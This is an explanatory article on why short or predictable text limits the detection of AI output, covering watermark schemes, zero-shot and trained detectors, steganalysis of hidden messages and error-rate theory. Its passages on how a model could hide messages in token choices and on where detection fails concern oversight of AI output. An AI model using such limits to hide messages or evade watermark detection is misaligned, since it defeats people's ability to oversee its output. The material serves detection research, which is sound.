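# How Length and Predictability Limit the Detection of AI Output: Watermarks, Text Detectors, Hidden Messages and Agent Actions

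## What detectors look for and how their errors are counted

Detecting AI output means inferring, from a text or a log of actions, whether a language model produced it. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Teachers run detectors on essays, online platforms run them on posts and reviews, and AI oversight researchers also want tests that reveal whether a model has hidden a message in its output. Nearly all the methods are statistical. The detector adds up the small amount of evidence from each piece of the output and flags the output if the total passes a threshold. A short output has few pieces to add up, and if the model had little choice about what to write, each piece provides almost no evidence.

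### How a language model picks its words

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) puts typical vocabularies at 50,000 tokens or more. Given the text so far, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The software then usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

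Entropy measures how uncertain that draw is. Su, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, write the entropy of a set of token probabilities P as

Ent(P) = −Σ P(w) log P(w),

where the sum runs over all tokens w. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats and base-two logarithms give it in bits. Suppose a story begins "The old house looked" and the model gives eight adjectives, "empty" and "grey" among them, a probability of one eighth each. The entropy is then log 8, about 2.08 nats or 3 bits. After "2 + 2 =" the model might put 99.9% on "4". If the remaining 0.1% falls on a single other token, the entropy is about 0.008 nats, more than 250 times less.

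In ordinary text, some words are much easier to predict than others. "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", and the opening of a standard for-loop largely determines the rest of the line. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that people and models complete such sequences in nearly the same way, so a detector can't use them to tell the two apart. Predictability also depends on the model. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) note that larger models tend to be more certain of their next token, and that training on human ratings of answers can lower entropy further.

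### Tests with a key: watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that the model's operator places in the token choices with a secret key. Anyone with the key can test for the pattern without the model or the prompt. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) divides watermarking schemes into those that change the token probabilities and those that replace only the random numbers used to draw tokens from those probabilities.

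The green-list method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues changes the probabilities of tokens. Before each draw, the software puts the previous token through a hash function, a fixed procedure that scrambles its input into a number. That number seeds a random split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The crudest version forbids red tokens, which damages the text when, for example, "Obama" is on the red list after "Barack". The softer version adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token. With δ = 2, if a green and a red token were equally likely, the green one's probability rises from 50% to 88%. If "4" has a probability of 99.9% and is red, the same boost raises the combined probability of all other tokens from 0.1% to only 0.7%. The watermark therefore appears mainly where the model had several plausible tokens to choose from. To test a text, the key holder rebuilds the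 lists and counts green tokens. In one example from the paper, where a quarter of the vocabulary was green at each step, a passage of 36 tokens contained 28 green ones. Unmarked text would contain 9 on average, and the probability of it containing at least 28 is about 6 in 100 trillion.

Scott Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), described a scheme of the second kind that he had developed while on leave at OpenAI. Researchers now call it the Gumbel-max watermark. The key and the preceding few tokens determine a number U(w) between 0 and 1 for every token w. In the formulation of Su and colleagues, the software then picks the token with the largest value of log U(w) / P(w). An unlikely token is picked only if its number is very close to 1, and each token is still picked with probability exactly P(w). The picked tokens tend to have high numbers. When four tokens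 are equally likely, the software picks the one with the highest of four random numbers, which averages 0.8, whereas a token in unmarked text averages 0.5. When only one token is possible, it is picked whatever its number is, so the average stays at 0.5 and the key holder learns nothing. The test adds up −log(1 − U) over the tokens of the text.

OpenAI never deployed the scheme. Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, a write-up of a talk from October 2025, attributes this partly to fear that customers would leave for an unmarked competitor. The scheme can also bias the text. Its random numbers depend on the recent tokens, so the same few words always produce the same numbers. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, found that this bias becomes noticeable on prompts such as a request for a list of 20 movies. Their method instead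 draws its random numbers from a long sequence that the operator and the tester share, and the tester looks for the stretch that best fits the text.

Google's SynthID-Text, which has marked the output of its Gemini models since 2024 (Anthropic has marked Claude's since August 2026), replaces the single draw with a tournament. In a small version with three rounds, the software draws eight candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, repeats allowed, and pairs them off. A keyed function assigns each token a 0 or a 1, and the higher value wins the match, with ties broken at random. A second function decides the next round and a third decides the final, whose winner becomes the next token. When two different tokens meet in the first round, there is a three in four chance that at least one holds a 1, so the winner's value averages 0.75. If both candidates are the same token, the average is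 0.5 and the match adds nothing to the watermark. The key holder recomputes these values, which Dathathri and colleagues call g-values, and averages them over all tokens and rounds. Their experiments generally used 30 rounds. With two candidates in each match, the token probabilities stay the same on average over the random seeds. Larger matches strengthen the mark but reduce quality somewhat.

### Tests without a key

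A zero-shot detector needs a reference model, which need not be the model suspected of writing the text. The simplest version averages the log-probability that the reference model assigns to each token. Reversing the sign of this average gives the log-perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is. Machine text usually has a higher average log-probability than human text, because language models tend to produce text that language models rate as likely. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, show how an unseen prompt defeats this test. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The answer was unremarkable given the request, but a reference model without the request gave it a higher perplexity than the average human text.

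Two newer detectors correct for this by comparing each token with what the reference model would have expected at the same spot. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, compute

d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ,

where log p(x) is the log-probability of the actual text, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation that result when the model redraws every token in its original context. Machine text typically scores around 3 and human text close to 0. Binoculars, the detector of Hans and colleagues, uses two related models. It divides the text's log-perplexity under one model by a "cross-perplexity", which measures how surprising the other model's predictions are to the first. A low ratio points to a machine. The capybara passage scored 0.73 against a threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars flagged it correctly.

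These scores measure how closely a text resembles what a model would write, not who wrote it, and some people write predictably. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the same essays, the rate dropped to 11.6%, even though they now contained AI writing.

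Trained classifiers are neural networks that learn to tell human from machine writing using labelled examples of both. Many start from RoBERTa, an existing language model that researchers adjust for the task, and companies such as GPTZero and Pangram sell their own. These classifiers can be very accurate on text like their training data. Schnell cites detectors that Jiang and colleagues built for graduate admission test essays, which separated human from ChatGPT writing almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native writers. Other subjects and newer models are harder, and Dathathri and colleagues note that such classifiers need continual retraining. Results also depend on what counts as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram both very rarely labelled human essays "AI", but that GPTZero's error rate rose about tenfold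 when "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts also counted.

Steganalysis tests for steganography, the concealment of a message in ordinary-looking text. Like watermarking, steganography relies on places where several tokens would do, because the choice among them can encode a few bits. Kuditipudi and colleagues class text watermarking as a special case of steganography. Unlike a watermark detector, an examiner who suspects a hidden message has neither the sender's key nor the message, and must know how often the model would make each choice if it were hiding nothing. If the sender's method favours three of the eight adjectives in the earlier example, the examiner can detect it with enough samples, but counting adjectives will not expose a method that uses all eight equally often.

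### False positives, power and z-scores

The false-positive rate is the share of innocent items that a detector flags. Innocent items are human texts for most detectors, unmarked texts for a watermark test and texts without a message for steganalysis. Power, which many papers call the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of target items that the detector flags at a stated false-positive rate. A stricter threshold lowers both rates, so power means little without the false-positive rate.

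A z-score says how many standard deviations a test score lies above its average for innocent items. For the green-list watermark, with G green tokens among T and a green list that covers a fraction γ of the vocabulary,

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z exceeds 4, which happens for about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. For a fixed share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the text's length. With γ = 1/2, a marked text with 60% green tokens has a z-score of about 1 at 25 tokens, 2 at 100 and 4 at 400. If the text is so predictable that the model has few choices and only 52% of tokens are green, z doesn't reach 4 until 10,000 tokens. A general minimum-length formula applies the same reasoning to any detector that averages scores over tokens.

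A watermark's operator can calculate the false-positive rate in advance, because the random lists determine how likely unwatermarked text is to score high by chance. The main problem is repetition. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name will collect green tokens, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once. *TextSeal* (2026) scores SynthID-Text with a similar z-score rather than that system's learned Bayesian detector, because a false positive in legal or regulatory use can amount to a wrongful accusation. Users of zero-shot detectors and trained classifiers can't calculate the false-positive rate this way. They have to measure it on samples of human writing, and the result holds only for writing like the samples.

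### Why good averages can hide low power

Many papers summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen machine text above a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Bao and colleagues tested detection methods on text from five models. Entropy alone scored 0.50, log-likelihood alone scored 0.87, and Fast-DetectGPT, which in effect adds the two and rescales the sum, scored 0.99.

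AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no school or platform would tolerate. If human and machine scores follow bell curves of the same width, with the machine average 2.33 standard deviations higher, the AUROC is 0.95. But the threshold that flags only 1% of human texts is also 2.33 standard deviations above the human average, so it falls at the machine average and the detector misses half of the machine texts. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it misses more than nine in ten. Accuracy can also mislead. On a test set that is half human and half machine, the best threshold for this detector gives 88% accuracy but wrongly flags about 12% of human writers. Where only 5% of texts come from a machine, a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate.

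Real detectors show the same gap. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested five of them on texts that averaged a little over 200 words. On text that a model had written from scratch, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.990 and a power of 91.2% at a 1% false-positive rate. On human text that a model had rewritten, its AUROC was still 0.874, but its power was only 30.8%. Hans and colleagues found that AUROC is often uncorrelated with power at false-positive rates below 1%. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the seven detectors it examined had been reported with strong AUROC figures but without their power at a fixed false-positive rate.

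A detector that ranks texts well can also perform badly if its threshold is poorly placed. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) describes a RoBERTa classifier with an AUROC of 0.995 on a set of short texts from an unfamiliar source. At its default threshold, it caught only 48% of the machine texts. A new threshold could fix this, but no threshold would work well for the overlapping bell curves above.

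### What a flag is worth

A moderator who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. This probability, called precision, depends on both the detector and how common machine text is. If 5% of 10,000 posts are machine-written and the false-positive rate is 1%, the 9,500 human posts produce 95 false flags. A detector with 90% power correctly flags 450 of the 500 machine-written posts, so about 83% of its flags are right. If power falls to 10%, as it can on short posts, there are only 50 correct flags and still 95 false ones, so precision drops to about 34%. The table gives the same calculation for other shares of machine text.

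| Share of posts that are machine-written | Precision at 90% power | Precision at 10% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 9% |
| 5% | 83% | 34% |
| 50% | 99% | 91% |

The false-positive rate matters just as much. Schnell gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Only about 16% of its flags are correct if 1% of essays come from AI, compared with 95% if half do. Readers therefore can't take a message such as "98% AI-generated" to mean a 98% chance that a machine wrote the essay. The number may be a rescaled score or an estimate of how many sentences look machine-made. Even a true probability would be correct only if the share of essays written by AI matched what the detector's makers assumed.

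## Theory: how much evidence a watermark can leave in each token

How much text a watermark test needs depends on the gap between the average token scores of marked and unmarked text, and on how much individual scores vary. Entropy limits this gap, and the limit has an exact form for watermarks that leave the model's probabilities unchanged.

### The minimum length for a test that averages scores

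Suppose that tokens in unmarked text score μ0 on average, with standard deviation σ0, and tokens in marked text score μ1, with standard deviation σ1. If the scores are independent, averaging over n tokens shrinks the scatter to σ0/√n and σ1/√n. The tester first places the threshold z(α) standard deviations above the unmarked average, where z(α) is the z-score that unmarked text exceeds with probability α:

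threshold = μ0 + z(α) σ0 / √n.

To flag a share 1 − β of marked texts, the marked average must lie z(β) of its own standard deviations above that threshold. For 90% power, z(β) is 1.28. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ((z(α) σ0 + z(β) σ1) / (μ1 − μ0))².

*How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) proves this formula for any detector that averages token scores, including the green-list watermark detector. Because the formula squares the gap μ1 − μ0, halving the gap quadruples the text length needed for detection, and no choice of threshold can compensate for a small gap.

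For a green list that covers half the vocabulary, each token scores 1 if it is green and 0 if it is red. Unmarked text has μ0 = 0.5 and σ0 = 0.5. If 75% of marked tokens are green, σ1 is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.43. Detection with a threshold of z = 4 and 90% power needs at least ((4 × 0.5 + 1.28 × 0.43) / 0.25)², or about 105 tokens. The table gives the result for other green shares.

| Green share in marked text | Tokens needed (z = 4, 90% power) |
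|---|---|
| 90% | 36 |
| 75% | 105 |
| 60% | 690 |
| 55% | 2,800 |
| 52% | 17,400 |

These lengths are longer than those at which the average marked text reaches z = 4 (for example, 400 tokens at a 60% share). When the average text just reaches the threshold, half of the marked texts still fall below it.

Neighbouring tokens are rarely independent. A predictable token is often part of a predictable phrase, so 100 tokens may carry only as much information as 60 independent ones. Janga and Zhan correct for this by dividing the minimum length by a ratio ρ between 0 and 1. In their simulation, each score had a correlation of 0.3 with the previous one, which makes ρ equal to (1 − 0.3)/(1 + 0.3), or about 0.54. The simulated machine tokens scored a quarter of a standard deviation above human ones. For 80% power at a 1% false-positive rate, the formula gives 161 tokens if the scores are independent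 and 298 with the correction. The shortest simulated length that reached 80% power was 300 tokens.

The correction is smaller for a watermark. If the tester counts repeated sequences only once, the secret key keeps the scores of unmarked text nearly independent, so only the spread of scores for marked text grows. In the example with a 75% green share, a ρ of 0.54 for marked text alone raises the minimum from 105 tokens to about 122. All these figures also assume that average scores follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true for texts of a few dozen tokens.

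The green share depends on how predictable the text is. Suppose δ = 2 and the model always chooses between two tokens. Half of the time, both tokens have the same colour and the watermark doesn't affect the choice. If the two tokens are equally likely, about 69% of the output is green and the test needs roughly 185 tokens. If the model prefers one token by 90% to 10%, the green share is 61% and the test needs about 580 tokens. At 99% to 1%, the share drops to 51.7% and the test needs about 24,000.

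### Why the evidence in a token equals its entropy

A better test than counting green tokens might need less text. To find the limit, we can imagine a tester who knows the key, the prompt and the model's probabilities. For each token, the tester calculates the probability of the observed combination of token and keyed random numbers in marked text, and divides it by the probability of the same combination in unmarked text. The logarithm of that ratio is the evidence from the token, and its average over marked text is the relative entropy. Su and colleagues prove that for every watermark that leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, the relative entropy per token equals the entropy of the next-token distribution.

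The proof compares marked text, where the random numbers determine the token, with unmarked text, where the two are independent. If the token is w, the numbers in marked text must belong to the set that produces w. This set has probability P(w), since otherwise the watermark would change how often the model picks w. In unmarked text, the numbers fall in this set only by chance, with probability P(w). The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/P(w), and its logarithm, the evidence from the token, is −log P(w). Averaging over tokens gives −Σ P(w) log P(w), which is the entropy of the model's distribution over tokens.

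In the earlier example of a story with eight equally likely adjectives, every adjective yields log 8, or 2.08 nats of evidence. After "2 + 2 =", the token "4" yields 0.001 nats, and the one-in-a-thousand alternative yields 6.9. That rare alternative accounts for most of the average of 0.008 nats. No scheme of this kind can exceed these averages, including the Gumbel-max watermark and the tournament with two candidates per match.

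Evidence and entropy both add up over a text. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) defines the entropy of a response as the sum of its next-token entropies, each averaged over the possible preceding tokens. To estimate it for a prompt, the researchers sampled four unmarked responses of 100 tokens each and averaged their next-token entropies at each position. They then measured detection separately for prompts with low and high total entropy.

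### The ideal minimum

An ideal test flags a text once the total evidence reaches ln(1/α), because unmarked text reaches that level with probability at most α. With an entropy of h nats per token, marked text gets there on average after

n = ln(1/α) / h

tokens. For a false-positive rate of one in a million, ln(1/α) is 13.8 nats. That takes 20 even two-way choices, since 2 multiplied by itself 20 times is just over a million.

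| False-positive rate | Evidence needed | Tokens at 1 nat each | Tokens at 0.1 nat | Tokens at 0.01 nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 nats | 5 | 46 | 461 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 nats | 9 | 92 | 921 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 nats | 14 | 138 | 1,382 |

In this ideal case, lowering the false-positive rate from one in 100 to one in a million only triples the length of text needed for detection. Predictability increases the required length much more.

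The limit also applies to individual outputs. *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) treats a watermark as a random list of outputs, determined by the key, that the tester will flag. A person might write the same text x by chance, so to keep the false-positive rate at or below α, x can be on the list for at most a share α of keys. If the model produces x with probability ρ(x), the test can flag the model's own copies of x at most α/ρ(x) of the time. For example, if a model answers a question with "Yes" half of the time and the false-positive rate is one in a million, no watermark that preserves the model's probabilities can flag more than two in a million of those answers. The tester can be sure of catching an output only if its probability is α or less.

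Huang and colleagues also describe a test that reaches this bound. The tester runs the model again on the same prompt with the same keyed random numbers and checks whether the same text comes out. If the text was likely to come out anyway, the test flags it only some of the time, to limit false positives. The tester needs the prompt and rarely has it, but they suggest using the test to filter training datasets that store prompts next to answers.

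Watermarks that change the model's probabilities, such as the green list, can exceed the limit. Huang and colleagues measure the change by total variation distance, the largest difference it makes to the probability of any set of outputs. A change of size ε lowers the share of missed texts by at most ε, so for a model that always gives the same answer, power can't exceed α + ε.

### Why practical tests recover less

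A tester who has only the text and the key doesn't know P(w), so they can't tell whether a token was one of eight good options or the only possible one. Su and colleagues explain that the ideal score depends on these unknown probabilities, and that a test built for the wrong probabilities could exceed its intended false-positive rate. Practical tests instead use a score that has the same distribution in all unmarked text. For the Gumbel-max watermark, this score is the chosen token's random number U.

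Keeping only that number discards the information in the numbers of the tokens that weren't chosen. Su and colleagues give a formula for the evidence that remains, which for k equally likely tokens is ln k − (k − 1)/k nats. With eight options, 1.20 of the 2.08 nats remain. With two, only 0.19 of 0.69 remain, so a false-positive rate of one in a million requires about 72 choices between equally likely tokens, instead of the 20 that would be enough with all the evidence. For the "2 + 2 =" example, less than 3% of the already tiny evidence remains. Even these figures assume that the tester knows the probabilities and uses them to weight each score.

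Tests that simply add up scores lose more, because tokens the model was forced to choose contribute noise. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) analyses a score that makes this loss easy to calculate. The scheme converts tokens to strings of zeros and ones, and the model outputs a 1 if a keyed random number u is at most the probability of a 1. The tester scores each 1 as ln(1/u) and each 0 as ln(1/(1 − u)). The score has an average and standard deviation of 1 in unmarked text, and the watermark raises the average by the entropy in nats.

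If a text consists of 20 even two-way choices, its total score exceeds the unmarked average by 20 × 0.69, or 13.9, and the standard deviation is √20, or 4.5, so z is about 3.1. Adding 80 forced symbols leaves the excess at 13.9 but raises the standard deviation to 10, so z falls to 1.4. The ideal test would ignore the forced symbols and still flag the text at a false-positive rate of one in a million. Su and colleagues observed this effect in generated text. When the model was set to produce more predictable output, simple sum tests missed slightly more marked texts as the texts grew longer, and they propose e-process tests as a remedy.

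Converting tokens to zeros and ones similarly increases the amount of text needed for detection. Christ and colleagues note that GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens requires about 17 binary digits per token. The digits share the token's entropy, but each adds its own noise. A test that simply sums the digits' scores therefore needs about 17 times as much text as one that uses a single score of the same quality for each token. A code that gives common tokens shorter strings reduces this increase.

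### How length grows as entropy falls

The score of Christ and colleagues also explains the usual scaling law. Marked text scores higher than unmarked text by an average of h per symbol, where h is the entropy per symbol, while the standard deviation of each symbol's score in unmarked text is 1 whatever the entropy. An average marked text therefore reaches a z-score of 4 when n = 16/h². At 0.1 nats per binary symbol, this sum test needs 1,600 symbols, while the ideal test needs 104 at the same false-positive rate. At 0.01 nats, they need 160,000 and 1,036. Each tenfold fall in entropy multiplies the length needed by 100 for the sum test but only by 10 for the ideal test.

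Kuditipudi and colleagues reach a similar result with a different measure of predictability. Their "watermark potential" is 1 minus the average probability that the model gave to the tokens it chose, so it is 0 when the model has no choice. For one of their watermarks, they prove that the probability of unmarked text scoring as well as the marked text falls exponentially with length times the square of the potential. They also prove a lower bound on the errors of any test for a watermark that leaves the text distribution unchanged, but this bound contains the potential without the square. The length needed for detection could therefore scale anywhere from roughly 1/potential to 1/potential², and they say that the lower bound is not tight.

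The constants in the first bound also make it a poor estimate of how many tokens detection needs in practice. With a potential of 0.5 and a shared sequence of 256 random numbers, the bound requires about 12,500 tokens to guarantee a p-value of 0.01. In the paper's experiments, a related watermark on two models reached that p-value with 35 tokens.

Huang and colleagues narrow the gap for a simplified text in which every token comes independently from the same distribution. They show that the best achievable length grows in proportion to

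(ln(1/h) / h) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/β)),

where β is the share of marked texts that the test may miss. They contrast this with the 1/h² rate of earlier work, including the green-list and Gumbel-max watermarks. If entropy falls from 0.1 to 0.01 nats, the new expression grows 20-fold and 1/h² grows 100-fold.

The extra factor ln(1/h) arises because the evidence in predictable text is concentrated in rare, surprising tokens. If every token in a text is as predictable as the "4" in "2 + 2 =", the average evidence reaches 13.8 nats after about 1,750 tokens. But the tester needs two one-in-a-thousand surprises to reach that level, and a text of that length contains at least two only about 52% of the time. Even the ideal test needs about 3,900 tokens for 90% power.

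If a text has enough entropy overall, a tester who doesn't know the model could in principle do nearly as well as one who does, and the same growth rate applies. Huang and colleagues prove that a suitable watermark exists, but they don't construct one. They also prove that if outputs can be highly predictable, not knowing the model can raise the share of missed texts by up to about 37 percentage points.

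The paper compares its replay test with four practical schemes, using published results from the MarkMyWords benchmark. The model was Llama 2 7B Chat, and the false-positive rate was below 2%. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the model's choices more predictable. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks its most likely token.

| Watermark | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
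| Green list | 65 | 63 | 77 | 136 |
| Gumbel-max | impossible | 890 | 190 | 93 |
| Inverse transform (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | impossible | over half missed | 434 | 222 |
| Binary (Christ and colleagues) | impossible | over half missed | over half missed | 386 |
| Replay test (Huang and colleagues) | impossible | 60.5 | 24 | 15 |

The numbers are the average minimum number of tokens needed for detection. As the theory predicts, the four schemes that preserve the model's probabilities need longer texts when there is less randomness, and detection is impossible when there is none. The green list still works at temperature zero because it changes which token is most likely. It needs less text at low temperatures, probably because a lower temperature magnifies the boost to green tokens along with every other difference between logits. The comparison favours the replay test, which uses the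 model and the prompt and makes no allowance for editing. The other schemes need neither the model nor the prompt, and they tolerate some changes to the text.

### Watermarks that outsiders cannot notice

A watermark can leave each token's probabilities unchanged and still be noticed, because schemes such as Gumbel-max cause repetition that someone can see by sending the same prompt many times. Cryptographers therefore use a stronger standard, undetectability, which requires that no program with a feasible running time can distinguish the marked model from the original without the key, however many prompts it sends. According to *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking for AI-generated content, no watermark can meet this standard if the program's running time is unlimited.

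Christ and colleagues built the first such scheme for language models. The software starts each response with ordinary random choices and tracks their empirical entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the text so far. Once this reaches λ bits, where λ is the security parameter that sets the strength of the cryptography, the opening words are so unlikely to recur that they can safely serve as a seed. The software combines the seed with the key to generate the random numbers for the rest of the response. The tester tries every possible opening of the text as the seed and checks whether the remaining text scores unusually high.

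The guarantee depends on the empirical entropy of the particular response rather than the average over responses, because a model might answer a prompt with one fixed word half of the time and a long poem otherwise, and only the poem could carry a mark. Christ and colleagues prove that their test almost always detects a watermarked response of L binary symbols if its empirical entropy is at least of order λ√L bits. The square root comes from the noise in a sum of L scores. If each symbol contributes h bits on average, the condition becomes hL ≥ cλ√L for some constant c, or L ≥ (cλ/h)², which is the inverse-square law again. They also prove that no undetectable scheme can mark outputs with low empirical entropy.

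*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) gives the constant for a version that also works on excerpts: an excerpt of L binary symbols needs (8/ln 2) × λ√L bits of entropy, or about 11.5λ√L. At λ = 128, a common choice in cryptography, an excerpt would need about 2.2 million symbols, or 128,000 tokens at 17 symbols each, even if every symbol were a fair coin flip. A 50-token post has at most 850 bits of entropy but would need about 43,000. Much of this excess comes from the very strict threshold for avoiding false positives. The test flags a text when its score exceeds the unmarked average by λ standard deviations, so λ = 128 is a threshold of z = 128, compared with 4 for the green list. A practical version could use a far lower threshold, but would lose the guarantee.

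A simpler construction in the same paper needs only about 6λ bits of entropy, with no square root. The software generates whole responses until a keyed function of one of them produces b zeros in a row. An unmarked text would pass this test with probability 2⁻ᵇ. For a false-positive rate of about one in a million, b is 20, and the model has to generate about a million responses for each one it outputs. Christ and colleagues leave open whether an efficient scheme can work with as little entropy.

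Later schemes aim to survive editing, which the first one tolerates only if a long enough block of text stays intact. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) replaces the model's random numbers with codewords. These look random to anyone without the key, but the key holder can recognise a codeword even after many of its symbols have changed. Each token that the model was forced to choose acts as an error in the codeword, so the text needs enough free choices to keep the errors within what the code can tolerate. Golowich and Moitra (2024) extend the approach to deliberate insertions, deletions and substitutions.

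*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) compares the entropy that these schemes require. Christ and Gunn's scheme needs a constant fraction of the tokens in a sufficiently long passage to have empirical entropy of order log |T|, where |T| is the size of the vocabulary. For 100,277 tokens, log₂ |T| is about 17 bits, the entropy of picking a token uniformly at random. The requirement is known only up to a constant factor, but it grows with the vocabulary. Encoding common tokens efficiently can reduce this requirement if the model's output stays close to a known distribution. Golowich and Moitra's scheme also requires entropy of order log |T|, and its vocabulary must grow with the security parameter.

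Mazor and colleagues remove the dependence on vocabulary size. Their scheme requires only that a constant fraction of the tokens in a sufficiently long passage each have one bit of empirical entropy, the equivalent of an even two-way choice.

| Scheme | Entropy required | Editing tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Christ and colleagues | order λ√L bits over L binary symbols | none within a long enough block |
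| Christ and Gunn | order log \|T\| per token, in a constant fraction of tokens | random substitution of just under half; random deletions under an extra assumption |
| Golowich and Moitra | order log \|T\| per token, with a vocabulary that grows with λ | deliberate edits to almost all tokens |
| Mazor and colleagues | one bit per token, in a constant fraction of tokens | random substitution of just under half; random deletions under an extra assumption |

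Lower entropy limits how much editing a watermark can survive. Mazor and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a long sequence of "Zero" and "One", each with probability one half. An editor who changes up to half of the words can produce half of all possible sequences. Either some of those edits remove the watermark, or the test flags at least half of all random sequences. Their result for deletions also requires either an assumption about how errors spread through the text or a stronger code that nobody has yet built. They call a strict form of the assumption unrealistic because it requires uncorrelated tokens with consistently high entropy, and tokens in natural language tend to have neither property.

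In *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, Wang and Shang (2025) judge that none of the earlier undetectable schemes is practical. They argue that the first scheme is not robust to editing, that Christ and Gunn's relies on an unrealistic model of errors, and that Golowich and Moitra's requires the vocabulary to grow with the security parameter, which real vocabularies don't do.

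All these guarantees are asymptotic. They describe what happens as the text and the security parameter grow, and phrases such as "sufficiently long" and "constant fraction" don't specify actual numbers. A requirement of one bit per token therefore doesn't mean that a 30-token post with 30 bits of entropy will be detected. The ideal minimum for a false-positive rate of one in a million is about 20 bits, so detecting the post is possible in principle, but a practical test will succeed only if its scores recover enough of the available evidence.

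## Theory: detection without a key, for AI text and for hidden messages

Without a key, a detector can only compare how probable a text is under two explanations. A teacher checking an essay asks whether a human or a machine wrote it, and an examiner asks whether the text contains a hidden message. If texts are almost equally probable under both explanations, no test can reliably tell which is correct from a short output.

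### A ceiling on every detector

Total variation distance (TV), which Huang and colleagues used to compare a model's output with and without a watermark, can also compare machine writing with human writing. For any set of texts, there is a probability that a machine's text falls in the set and a probability that a human's does. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all possible sets, such as the set of all essays that contain a certain phrase. TV is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

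A detector also picks out a set of texts, namely the ones it flags. Its power therefore can't exceed its false-positive rate by more than TV. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC, which is the area under a graph of power against the false-positive rate. The highest curve that TV allows starts at a power equal to TV, rises at 45 degrees until power reaches 100% and then stays flat. The area under it gives

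AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

| TV between human and machine texts | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible power at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

Most detectors fall short of these ceilings, even with an ideal score. The AUROC reaches its limit only if every text is one that only machines produce, only humans produce, or both produce equally often. The overlapping bell curves in the earlier example have a TV of 0.76, which would allow an AUROC of 0.97 and a power of 77% at a 1% false-positive rate, but the actual figures were 0.95 and 50%.

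Nobody can compute TV for real essays, because the number of possible texts is too large. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV shrinks as models improve, and they support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained small neural networks to imitate artificial three-token texts, and the larger ones came closer to the true distribution. In the second, they sorted tokens into five groups and compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The estimated TV fell as model size increased, at every text length they tried.

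Those models learned only to imitate text. Chat models are also trained on human ratings, which may move their style away from ordinary human writing. The bound also works in reverse, so detector results give a minimum for TV. Perrone and Romano measured 91.2% power at a 1% false-positive rate for Fast-DetectGPT on text written from scratch, which implies a TV of at least 0.90 for their texts of about 200 words. For human texts that a model had rewritten, the AUROC of 0.874 implies a TV of at least 0.50. The models' output in that test was therefore still clearly distinguishable from human writing, although short excerpts from the same texts would have a lower TV.

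The bound does little to limit watermark detection because, as Sadasivan and colleagues note, the distance between watermarked and human text can be close to 1.

### Why more text raises the ceiling

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one sample. Someone who suspects that a bot runs a social media account can collect many of its posts. If human and machine samples differ at all, TV for the whole collection approaches 1 as the collection grows. Their theorem considers independent samples that each have a TV of δ. As printed, it requires

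n = Ω((1/δ²) log(1/(1 − ε)))

samples for the best possible detector to reach an AUROC of ε. The symbol Ω normally means "at least in proportion to", so the theorem looks like a minimum. The proof instead shows that a certain number of samples is enough. It takes the set of texts with the largest difference and counts how many samples fall into it. As n grows, the human and machine counts separate.

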